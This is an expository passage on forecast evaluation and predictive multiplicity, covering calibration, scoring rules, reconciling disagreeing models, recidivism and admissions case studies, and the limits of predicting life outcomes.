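They are right that calibrated forecasts can be useless, as Henry's nearly are. But miscalibrated forecasts can do harm that calibrated ones cannot. Suppose a forecaster announces 20% on days when it rains 40% of the time. People who follow her forecasts leave their umbrellas at home, at an average cost of 1.2 units a day, when carrying them would have cost 0.6. Economists call the difference of 0.6 regret. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that for any set of costs, the regret of people who act on a forecaster's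 figures equals her miscalibration, measured with the scoring rule that those costs define. If she is calibrated, no user can do better by systematically treating one of her figures as another. Calibration therefore helps with decisions as well as communication, though this result covers only people who have no information besides the forecast.

### Two models with the same score

The clinic's four models rank in the same order for every user. Whatever the user's threshold for acting, the model with both features does at least as well as the smoking model, which does at least as well as the exercise model. For other pairs of models, which one does better depends on the threshold.

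Suppose that 40% of a population will have a heart attack without treatment. Model C gives a probability of 0.8 to 20% of people and 0.3 to the rest. Model D gives 0 to 20% of people and 0.5 to the rest. Both models are calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.20. A doctor can treat anyone. Treating a person who would have had a heart attack gains 1 − t, and treating anyone else loses t. Treating someone with probability p therefore gains p − t on average, so the doctor should treat people whose probability is above t. The umbrella decision has this form, with t = 0.25.

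| t | Average gain per person with C | Average gain per person with D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 (treat everyone) | 0.24 (treat 80%) |
| 0.4 | 0.08 (treat 20%) | 0.08 (treat 80%) |
| 0.6 | 0.04 (treat 20%) | 0 (treat no one) |

When t is low, as it might be for a cheap pill, D is better because it identifies people who don't need the pill. When t is high, as it might be for a dangerous operation, C is better because it identifies people who are very likely to benefit. The doctor can't tell from the Brier scores which model to use.

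C and D have equal scores because the Brier score averages over all thresholds, and D's advantage below 0.4 exactly balances C's advantage above it. If a person with forecast p does not have a heart attack, the doctor makes a mistake at every threshold t below p and loses t each time. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this loss is p²/2. If the person does have a heart attack, the doctor makes a mistake at every threshold above p, and the average loss is (1 − p)²/2. Both averages are half the Brier penalty.

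Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, found a real case where the better forecast depended on the user, among forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but Trinity's forecasts were better for users with thresholds up to about 0.3 and the Korean ones were better above 0.5. Trinity also did better under the logarithmic score, which uses the same −log p penalty as Solomonoff's guarantee. The Korean score was infinite because the agency had given zero probability to an outcome that occurred. Forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration were better than the Korean ones at every threshold, so that comparison doesn't depend on the user's aims.

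Other scores put more weight on particular thresholds. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions counts a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad, which amounts to setting t at 0.5. C gets 72% right and D gets 60%. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) object that in cancer screening a missed case may mean death and a false alarm may mean unnecessary treatment, so equal weights are hard to defend. Yet the share of correct predictions was the most common measure in the papers they surveyed from two large machine-learning conferences in 2024.

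Medical statisticians have made a related complaint that the Brier score includes thresholds no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues address this with a version that averages only over a plausible range of thresholds. For a decision whose threshold lies somewhere between 5% and 20%, that version would rank D above C.

### Do values belong in the choice of model?

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements in their work as scientists. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

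Another American philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to other people. Weather forecasting seems to support his view. Grace announces a 60% chance of rain without knowing whether her listeners mind getting wet, and each listener applies their own threshold for taking an umbrella.

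Models C and D show a limit to Jeffrey's reply. If a hospital can run only one of them, the better choice depends on which treatments its doctors are considering. Using the Brier score does not avoid this judgement, since giving every threshold equal weight is also a choice. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast that assigns zero probability to something that then happens. The German economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, said that this too expressed a value judgement, which he found "unacceptable".

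More information could remove the need for this particular choice. Suppose no one to whom C gives 0.8 is given 0 by D. A model that used the information behind both would give 0.8 to 20% of people, 0 to another 20% and 0.4 to the remaining 60%, for a Brier score of 0.176. It would do as well as D at low thresholds and as well as C at high ones, so the hospital could adopt it without asking how the doctors would use it. But to build it, the hospital would need records of both models' features for the same people, and Venn lacked such records for consumptive Englishmen in Madeira.

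The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that values also enter before there is any probability to report. In one of her examples, pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer in rats had to classify slides of liver tissue, some of which were ambiguous. Counting ambiguous slides as tumours risks needless regulation, and not counting them risks harm to people exposed to dioxin. The definition of a wet day raises a milder version of this problem. If a forecaster counts every trace of rain, a walker who minds only heavy rain will carry an umbrella too often, even though the forecasts are calibrated for rain as the forecaster defines it.

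## Two accurate models that disagree about the same people

Models C and D had equal Brier scores, and the hospital could choose between them by asking which treatments its doctors had in mind. In 2025, the computer scientist Aaron Roth and the philosopher Alexander Tolbert described a harder choice. A hospital has two models that estimate each patient's chance of returning within 12 weeks of discharge. Staff have checked both models on every group of patients they could think of, and both predict about the right number of readmissions in each group. Yet the models give very different probabilities to a large share of the same patients.

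Suppose the hospital sends nurses to visit the patients with the highest probabilities. Many patients would get visits under one model but not the other, and the hospital would struggle to explain its choice of model to them. Venn's question about John Smith concerned one man, while Roth and Tolbert wanted to know whether the arbitrariness in individual predictions accumulates when a hospital makes thousands of them.

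Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where several models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. The American statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to it in 2001, calling it the "Rashomon effect" after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. It can occur whenever models make mistakes, because equally accurate models can be wrong about different people. If two models each classify 30% of people wrongly and never make the same mistake, they disagree about 60% of people.

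### Checking many groups at once

The hospital's checks are a form of multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. In Roth and Tolbert's version, a model is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if its average prediction in each group is within a chosen margin of the observed rate. The groups can overlap, and they can depend on the model, as with the group of all patients for whom it predicts 0.2.

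We can build such a model by starting with any model, finding a group for which its average prediction is too far from the observed rate, shifting all its predictions for that group by the difference, and repeating. The number of records we need grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so we need only about twice as many records for a million groups as for a thousand. It also grows as the smallest group gets rarer, which rules out groups of one or two people.

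A hospital can check multicalibration with its existing records, which it cannot do for Salmon's homogeneity or Dawid's computable calibration. The drawback is that two multicalibrated models can still disagree.

In the clinic example from the beginning, the smoking model's predictions are 0.1 away from the observed rate in each of the four groups, and the exercise model's are 0.2 away. With a margin of 0.2, both models pass on all four groups and on every combination of them. But their predictions differ by 0.3 for Ruth and the other smokers who exercise, and for the patients who neither smoke nor exercise.

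### Using the disagreement as a test

In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and the philosopher Scott Weinstein use the disagreement itself to find the group that nobody had thought to check. Their procedure has these steps:

1. Choose a margin ε, and find everyone to whom the two models give probabilities more than ε apart. Stop if these people make up less than some small share α of the population.
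2. Split them into two groups according to which model gives the higher probability.
3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the observed rate.
4. Find the worst error, taking into account both its size and the size of the group. Shift that model's predictions for that group by the error, so that their average is right.
5. Go back to the start with the corrected model.

At least one model always has an error to correct, because the models' averages within each group differ by more than ε and the observed rate cannot be close to both. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.3, for example, any observed rate is at least 0.15 away from one of them. Dawid's successful forecasters had to converge for the same reason.

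Each correction also improves the Brier score. Let Δ be the observed rate in the group minus the model's average prediction there. For a person with prediction f and outcome e, the penalty changes from (e − f)² to (e − f − Δ)², which lowers it by

2Δ(e − f) − Δ²

The average of e − f over the group is Δ, so the average reduction is 2Δ² − Δ², or Δ². The Brier score for the whole population therefore falls by the group's share of the population times Δ².

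As long as the models disagree about at least a share α of people, the larger of the two groups contains at least α/2 of the population, and one model is wrong by at least ε/2 in that group. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score by at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8. Because a Brier score can't fall below zero, the procedure must stop after a limited number of corrections.

Roth and Tolbert consider two models with Brier scores of at most 0.1. They calculate, leaving out constant factors, that making the models agree within 0.05 on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 records. With the constants in the 2023 theorem, the guaranteed maximum for the same settings is 25,600 rounds, which a computer could still run quickly.

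The number of records does not depend on how complicated the models are or how many facts they use. This matters for the old objection that a model describes only the class of people who share the same recorded facts, never the individual. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein answer that we can add any missing fact to the record. Their guarantee would be the same even if the record gave the position of every molecule in a patient's body.

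### Reconciling the clinic's models

With ε = 0.2, the clinic's smoking and exercise models disagree on half of the patients: the smokers who exercise and the nonsmokers who don't. The exercise model has the larger error in both groups, so the procedure raises its prediction from 0.3 to 0.5 for the smokers who exercise and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3 for the nonsmokers who don't. Each correction changes the prediction by 0.2 for a quarter of the patients, so it lowers the Brier score by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01.

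| Group | Observed rate | Smoking model | Exercise model before | Exercise model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke and exercise | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Smoke only | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exercise only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Brier score | | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The two models now differ by only 0.1 for every patient, so the procedure stops. But neither matches the model that uses both features, which gives each group its observed rate and scores 0.19. The smokers who don't exercise have the highest risk in the clinic, with 70 admissions among 100 patients. The smoking model predicts only 60 and the exercise model only 50, but the procedure never examined this group because the two models were already within 0.2 of each other there.

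The corrections also introduced an error. The exercise model used to correctly predict 60 admissions among the 200 patients who exercise, but now it predicts 80. It gives 0.5 to every smoker and 0.3 to everyone else, so it no longer takes exercise into account. Roth and Tolbert propose adding each newly found group to the list of groups and continuing to check the model on every group in the list.

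In this small clinic, the remedy works completely if we allow no margin of error. A model that predicts the correct number of admissions for all patients, smokers, patients who exercise and smokers who exercise must predict 50 for the last group. Subtraction then gives 70 for smokers who don't exercise, 10 for non-smokers who exercise and 30 for patients who do neither, which are the observed numbers. A real hospital records hundreds of features, so it has far more combinations of features than patients and cannot check them all.

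A smaller margin also helps. With ε = 0.05, the clinic's two models need five corrections, after which their predictions are less than 0.04 apart and their Brier scores are just under 0.20. Their predictions for smokers who don't exercise are still wrong.

### Does this solve the problem?

Roth and Tolbert accept that nobody can determine the right reference class for one person. They claim that a hospital never has to accept two equally well-supported models that give substantially different predictions for many patients, because it can use the disagreement to show that one model is wrong and improve it. The mathematics is sound, but how much it settles in practice depends on what the two sides already share.

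As with Dawid's theorem, both models must be about the same population. A model based on carriers in family clinics and one based on UK Biobank volunteers could each be accurate for its own population and still disagree about the mother whose doctors found her BRCA1 mutation by accident. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein acknowledge that if the records are a skewed sample, two models that agree on 99% of the sample may not agree on 99% of the population.

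To disagree, two models must also be predicting the same event. One prison service may count any new arrest as reoffending, and another may count only a new prison sentence. Models of the two events will give different predictions for many people, and no record of outcomes can show that either model is mistaken.

They also need records of patients that neither model was trained on, because a model fits its training data better than new cases. The hospital needs both models' features for these patients. A clinic that recorded only exercise could not use the corrected exercise model, because it would not know which patients smoked.

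Even when these conditions hold, the predictions the models agree on depend on which models the clinic started with. Let ε be 0.05. If the clinic reconciles the smoking model with the model that has no features, both become the smoking model and give Ruth 0.6. If it reconciles the smoking model with the model that uses both features, both become the two-feature model and give her 0.5. The models in each pair agree perfectly, and only the Brier scores show that the second pair's predictions are better.

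Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein openly promise agreement, not truth, and suggest that the prospect of agreement makes individual probabilities objective "to this extent". That is a fair description, because outcomes determine which model has to change, anyone with the records can repeat the test, and nobody needs to believe in true individual risks. But a hospital that stops when its two models agree has learned only that they can no longer be used to correct each other.

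One way to keep a model under scrutiny is to make it "contestable". Its owner sets aside a stock of fresh records, and anyone may then name a group they think the model gets wrong. If the group is large enough and the model's average prediction for it is far enough from the observed rate, the owner has to correct the model. The same records can be used for a very large number of challenges. This improves on Cheng's proposal for courts, where the judge chose between the models the two parties offered, because a challenger can bring a new group at any time.

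They also discuss an objection from Konstantin Genin. Suppose a hospital has reconciled two models so that they agree within one percentage point for 99% of people, but a man called Kasey is in the other 1%. He has no reason to care that the models agree about most other people. The authors reply that few people are in Kasey's position, at most 1,000 in a hospital with 100,000 patients, so the hospital can send these cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours the patient. This is a sensible policy, but it leaves Kasey's probability as unsettled as John Smith's.

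### Trying it on real data

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) reported the first test of the procedure on real data in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*. They used five datasets common in fairness research, covering reoffending, crime rates, income, credit and answers to a US census survey. They trained pairs of models on 60% of each dataset, reconciled them on another 20% and measured the results on the rest. The models in a pair differed in type, training records or features. A pair qualified if its Brier scores were within 0.05 of each other and its predictions differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of people.

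The number of rounds is not an obstacle in practice. The procedure finished within seven rounds in all 4,517 runs, although the theorem would have allowed between 344 and 5,256. In nearly every run the share of people the models disagreed about fell to zero, and the models' scores generally improved.

However, the condition of similar accuracy was loose. A gap of 0.05 in the Brier score is as large as the gap between the clinic's best model (0.19) and the model that gives every patient 0.4 (0.24). Some of the disagreements the procedure removed may therefore have been between one model and a clearly worse one, an easier case than the one that worried Roth and Tolbert.

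Behzad and colleagues also reconciled collections of models one after another. The order affected the final error, which on the income data was 0.155 for one order and 0.146 for another. Reconciling the models in sequence did better than choosing a model at random or taking a majority vote, although a vote returns only 0 or 1, which the Brier score penalizes heavily. On the task with a numerical outcome, a plain average of the models did better than reconciling them.

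Averaging two models mixes one model's errors into the result, whereas reconciliation can correct them. In another experiment, the researchers replaced one model's predictions for the second-largest racial group with random numbers. After reconciliation, that model was almost as accurate for the group as its partner, because the procedure used the models' disagreement to find the group and correct the predictions there.

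But no procedure that starts from disagreement can find errors the models share, such as those about the clinic's smokers who don't exercise. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) make this point in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* and add two steps. One checks each model against the outcomes of the people most similar to the person in question, whether or not the models disagree about that person. This addresses shared errors, although someone has to decide what counts as similar.

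Their other step is harder to defend. When a person's outcome contradicts nearly all the models, this step assumes the record is an outlier and changes it. If the models gave a patient a 5% risk and she was admitted, the training data may then list her as not admitted. That makes sense when the records contain many clerical errors, but otherwise it removes the evidence that could have shown that all the models were wrong about patients like her. Haghighat and colleagues found that this step alone did not reliably reduce disagreement, and they recommend it mainly as preparation for the other steps.

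### When models agree without being made to

Some models need no reconciling, because two teams that train them separately will get almost the same predictions. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, work out when this happens. They measure disagreement by D, the average squared difference between two models' predictions, and start from an identity that links it to accuracy. If B₁ and B₂ are the two models' average squared errors and B is the error of a model that averages their predictions, then

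D = 2(B₁ + B₂ − 2B)

This holds for the clinic's original models. They differ by 0.3 for half of the patients and by 0.1 for the other half, so D is 0.05. The smoking model scores 0.20, the exercise model scores 0.23 and the average of their predictions scores 0.2025. These scores give the same value for D, since 2 × (0.43 − 0.405) = 0.05.

The identity means that when two models' predictions differ a lot, averaging them improves accuracy substantially. This means that if averaging would barely improve accuracy, the predictions must be similar. The average of two neural networks of a given size is a network of twice that size. So if doubling the size would hardly improve accuracy, two teams that each find a nearly optimal network of the original size will end up with similar predictions, even if the networks are quite different internally.

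The same holds for decision trees and for several ways of combining many small models. In one of these, called stacking, a team trains k models and fits a weighted combination of their predictions. The expected disagreement between two teams is at most four times the reduction in error they would get from doubling k. If doubling k would lower the error by 0.001, D is at most 0.004, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.06 between the two teams' predictions.

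A team can use this without knowing anything about the other team. It keeps doubling the size of its model, measures the error each time on records it has set aside, and stops when the error levels off.

However, this agreement is not evidence of accuracy. Eaton and colleagues imagine a pool of small models that are nearly all useless, except for one perfect model. Teams that draw a few models from the pool will agree closely on poor predictions. Their error will drop suddenly only when they draw enough models to find the perfect one. The result also assumes that both teams draw their data from the same source and that training finds a nearly optimal model of its size, which may not happen in practice.

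### Reoffending in Catalonia

The amount of disagreement between equally accurate models varies widely. Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, and staff and judges consider its results in parole decisions. For *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They counted someone as a reoffender only if a new sentence put them back in prison within five years. This required care because courts are slow and people sometimes return to prison for a crime they committed before their earlier sentence.

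Singh and Castillo searched for simple models that add up whole-number points for 43 features and compare the total with a cut-off. They found 78 that had about the same accuracy on the training data and were similar in how evenly their errors were spread across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They then applied all 78 to the 1,881 people released in 2019.

Although the models gave quite different numbers of points to the same features, two of them picked at random made the same prediction about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time. If 78 models are each wrong about 30% of people, agreement could be as low as 57%, according to Singh and Castillo's worst-case formula.

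Yet all 78 models agreed about only some 70% of people. For each of the other 30%, more than 500 people, at least one model predicted reoffending and at least one did not. The two results are consistent because a large majority of the models agreed in most of these disputed cases. Two randomly chosen models disagree about a disputed person roughly 30% of the time, as they would if 14 of the 78 models dissented. Most of the disputed people had scores close to the cut-off.

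Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the models produces, so that the tool predicts reoffending only if all of them do. This method classified about 71% of the people released in 2019 correctly, compared with about 65% for the simple models the search started from. It wrongly predicted reoffending for 28% of those who did not reoffend, down from 43%, but it missed 31% of those who did, up from 17%. The existing RisCanvi model missed 84% of those who reoffended.

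These results don't show that the lowest score is generally closest to the truth. Singh and Castillo point out that most released prisoners do not reoffend, and that for people released between 2015 and 2018, their training data could include only those who had already reoffended, because the five years were not yet over for the rest. As a result, about 55% of the people in the training data were reoffenders, compared with 29% in the 2019 test, so any rule that lowered the scores had a good chance of improving accuracy.

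The better argument for the rule is legal. Courts traditionally resolve doubt about whether to punish someone in that person's favour, and a dispute between equally good models is a kind of doubt. But this is a judgement about which mistakes are worse. A hospital deciding whom to visit at home would have the opposite concern, and might give each patient the highest score.

Reconciling the 78 models would have been another option, but a reconciled model consists of the original points table plus a list of corrections for particular groups, so it is no longer a simple table that a prisoner or a social worker could check by hand. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein stress that their result depends on leaving the form of the final model unrestricted. If it has to be of a fixed kind, predictive multiplicity can persist.

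### Two scores for one applicant

Whether such disagreement affects anyone depends on how people use the predictions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions round. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on how likely the university would have been to admit a similar applicant in the past. They used the score to decide which applications to read early or look at again, but the university did not admit or reject anyone on the score alone.

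The researchers built two models with the same method and features, training one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant from past records, one model would rank the admitted applicant higher about 87% of the time and the other about 88%. But the models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, and the average gap was about one and a half points. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see, and the officers did not know which model it came from.

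Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points. A difference at least that large would arise about one time in five if the choice of score had no effect (p = 0.21). The effect also did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by the arbitrary choice between models.

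The experiment rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point, so the score does not decide who gets in. An effect of one point remains possible, and because only about 4% of these applicants got in, it would have raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

The experiment also doesn't show why the effect was small. The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but ignored differences of a point or two. In an office that rejected everyone below a certain score, the same two models would have led to different decisions about many applicants.

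Two models can also agree almost everywhere and still lead people to act differently, a result that Lee and colleagues credit to Du, Ngo and Wu. Suppose the clinic uses one of its reconciled models to offer home visits to every patient whose probability is above 0.55. The smoking model gives all 200 smokers 0.6, so they all get visits. The exercise model gives them 0.5, even after its corrections, so nobody does. The models differ by at most 0.1 for any patient, but half of the patients get visits under one and not the other. Under the model with both features, only the 100 smokers who don't exercise would get visits.

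### Telling people about the disagreement

If nobody can remove the disagreement entirely, people who use a model could at least be told where it occurs. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that European law already supports this. The EU's AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems, including many used in education and employment. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the rules on documentation refer to "degrees of accuracy for specific persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues take this to mean that good average accuracy is not enough.

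Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a measure called the conflict ratio. A company trains many models and keeps those that are nearly as accurate as the best one. A person's conflict ratio is the share of these models that disagree with the majority, so it runs from 0, when they all agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. A Catalan prisoner about whom 14 of 78 models disagreed with the majority would have a ratio of 0.18. Whoever uses the system could then send people with high ratios to a human decision-maker, though Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act does not currently require this.

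Estimating the ratio takes little computation. On data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, 500 models were enough to find some conflict for 48% of people. Listing every sufficiently accurate model of one simple type produced more than two million models but raised the share only to 52%.

The main difficulty is that the ratio depends on how the company builds its collection of models. In a simulation, Frohnapfel and colleagues made the outcome a coin toss for half of the cases, so good models should have split evenly on them. When all the models learned from the same 8,000 records, they agreed far too often. When each model learned from a different random selection of those records, most of the expected conflict appeared. A company that wanted to report little conflict could therefore train all its models on identical data, or keep only the few that performed closest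 to the best one.

A low ratio also does not mean that a prediction is likely to be right. If every model gives an applicant a 55% probability of repaying a loan, and the bank lends to anyone above 50%, all the models lead to the same decision and the ratio is 0. But the bank should expect 45 out of 100 such applicants to default.

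## Predicting how children's lives turn out

In the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest to see how well anyone could predict the lives of American teenagers and their families, the models agreed closely with one another but were all badly wrong. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) reports the results. The contest used a study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the parents at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. Over time they had added interviews with teachers and the children, vocabulary and reading tests, and observations of the home. They had also interviewed the families when the child was 15, but had not yet released those answers.

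Each of 160 teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of them. The outcomes were the child's grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, eviction, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers scored the final entries on 1,591 families whose outcomes no team had seen, using

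R² = 1 − (sum of (y − ŷ)²) / (sum of (y − ȳ)²)

Here y is the actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the training families. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting ȳ for every family scores 0.

*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) lists the best R² scores: 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades, 0.06 for grit, 0.05 for eviction and for job training, and 0.03 for job loss. With a score of 0.19, the typical error is only 10% smaller than it would be from predicting the average grade for every child. For a yes-or-no outcome, R² is one minus the Brier score divided by the uncertainty, so the clinic's model with both smoking and exercise would score about 0.21. That model is calibrated, so a model's probabilities can be right on average even when its R² is low.

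The organisers also built a benchmark from four variables picked by an expert: the mother's race, marital status and education when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome, or of something close to it, from age 9. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this benchmark, and many were worse.

The teams used very different methods but made very similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most dissimilar entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Averaging the entries therefore improved accuracy only slightly, as the identity linking disagreement to accuracy implies, and there was little disagreement to reconcile.

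### Four teenagers the best model got wrong

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) held 114 interviews with members of 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's predictions. The lead interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades. The table shows four cases, under invented names, with grades on a scale from 1 to 4. Bella's grades come from Salganik and Edin.

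| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the interviews revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father died and her mother became depressed |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He attended online school from the basement that term and often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt helped her and her mother |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She fought with her mother, who sometimes threw her out |

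The researchers could not have recorded Bella's loss or Charles's basement when the children were 9, because both came later. They could have asked about the people who helped Lola, but did not. They did ask Hennessey how close she felt to her mother, and she chose "not very close", the lowest of four answers. That put her in the same category as children whose homes were probably much calmer.

The size of the prediction error for Charles also depends on how the researchers defined the outcome. His grades recovered once his mother made him work upstairs, so the prediction would have been much closer if the outcome had been his average over all of high school.

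Lundberg and colleagues gathered these stories after the fact, and people who look back on a bad year can usually find a reason for it. Some children's grades don't fall after they lose a parent. The researchers also didn't find in the interviews a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

### Irreducible error

Lundberg and colleagues use a standard formula to split a model's error in two. Write X for a person's recorded features, Y for the outcome, f(X) for the prediction, and m(X) for the average outcome among everyone with the same features. Then

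average of (Y − f(X))² = average of (Y − m(X))² + average of (m(X) − f(X))²

The learning error is the average of (m(X) − f(X))², the squared gap between the group's average and the prediction. More cases or a better method can reduce it. The average of (Y − m(X))², the squared gap between a person's outcome and their group's average, is called the irreducible error. A model that uses only X can't reduce it, because it gives everyone in the group the same prediction.

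The name is misleading, because a new feature can reduce this error too. Suppose someone records a further feature Z, and write m(X, Z) for the average among people who share both X and Z. Then

average of (Y − m(X))² = average of (Y − m(X, Z))² + average of (m(X, Z) − m(X))²

Recording Z therefore lowers the irreducible error or leaves it unchanged, just as extra information never worsens the best achievable Brier score.

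The clinic's smoking model has an average squared error of 0.20. How much of this error is irreducible depends on which features we treat as recorded.

| Recorded features | Irreducible error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.20 | 0 |
| Smoking and exercise | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| The same, plus family history in Ruth's group | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| Enough facts to settle every outcome | 0 | 0.20 |

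The model, the patients and the admissions are the same in every row.

Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that any claim about what is irreducible depends on the information available. They assume that some randomness would remain even with perfect records, but argue that nobody can measure it because nobody knows what people will one day be able to record. Quantum chance might supply some of that randomness, but it is unclear how much of it would affect a child's grades.

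### Why a low score doesn't reveal a limit

R² depends only on the sum of irreducible and reducible error, so we can't tell from a low score which is responsible. Imagine a yes-or-no outcome that happens to half of all children. In one world, a coin toss decides it for each child. In another, it happens whenever the family answered "yes" to an odd number of 20 particular questions, where each answer is equally likely to be yes or no and is unrelated to the others. A model could score low in either world, but its error would be irreducible only in the first, because in the second the 20 answers fully determine the outcome.

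A team that tested the answers one at a time, or in any combination of up to 19 of the 20, would find no connection with the outcome in either world and would score about 0. Looking for families with identical answers wouldn't help much, because 20 answers have more than a million combinations and the Challenge had 2,121 training families. A team that guessed the form of the rule could find it, but nobody could tell from a score of 0 that a rule existed. Nobody can rule out a hidden pattern by running a program that learns every pattern, either, because Putnam proved that no such program exists.

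Real rules are unlikely to be so perverse, but the Challenge had the same shortage of cases. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who cuts the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allows only simple effects and interactions between pairs. The model would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate. Adding families would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Asking each family more questions would reduce the irreducible error, but it could increase the learning error because the model would have more to estimate from the same families. The number of possible cases is also limited, which Narayanan and Salganik (2020) call "the 8 billion problem" in *Limits to prediction*, their notes for a university course.

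*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives two conditions for concluding that lives are inherently unpredictable. The models and data must be good enough to come close to the best possible predictions from the recorded features, and the low scores must not be due to missing features or a poorly defined outcome. The Challenge met neither condition, since it had three times as many variables as families and the interviews turned up relevant facts that nobody had recorded. It is reasonable to draw the weaker conclusion that predictions from the data people usually have will probably be poor, especially for young people in disadvantaged families. Outcomes in middle age may be easier to predict. One study of Americans in their forties reached an R² of 0.53 for hourly wages.

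### Richer records and newer models

Later researchers have tested several of these explanations. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A regression on the single most useful feature did almost as well as the chosen model, with a median gap in R² of 0.01.

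But the scores varied widely, reaching 0.63 for whether the child's carer was married to the other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. Scales that combine several answers were easier to predict than single answers, with a median score of 0.06 against 0.02, presumably because accidents like Charles's term in the basement partly cancel out. So there is no single limit on how well life outcomes can be predicted. Cantrell and colleagues used established methods, and they leave open how well newer ones would do, such as models already trained on many other tables of data.

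Dutch data offer a better test of whether the Challenge had too few families. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams could train on government registers covering about four million people, while others had a survey with known outcomes for only 987 training cases. The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines the share of predicted parents who had a child with the share of actual parents the model identified, and has a maximum of 1.

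The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates the survey model's score, but that model stayed ahead after two adjustments for this (0.68 and 0.63). It also made smaller errors when both models made predictions for the same people. Much of its advantage came from people's answers about whether and when they wanted a child. A model that used only those answers scored 0.64. The registers did not include this information, and their millions of tax, job and housing records did not make up for its absence.

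Training on more people and using more elaborate methods helped less. The register model gained little from training on more than about 100,000 people. A transformer trained on life histories and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57, slightly below the winning set of decision trees. These results suggest that the methods had extracted most of what they could from the registers, though an untried method might do better.

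Sivak and colleagues also tried to calculate a limit directly. They simulated a population in which having a child depends only on age, partnership, the wish for a child, and luck in conceiving, in carrying a pregnancy to term and in contraception. A model given the first three scored between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data the simulation was meant to represent and on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. They acknowledge that some of this luck may come from measurable genetic or environmental factors, and that including luck in work and relationships would lower the limit. Their estimate therefore depends on current knowledge of biology and a simplified account of people's plans.

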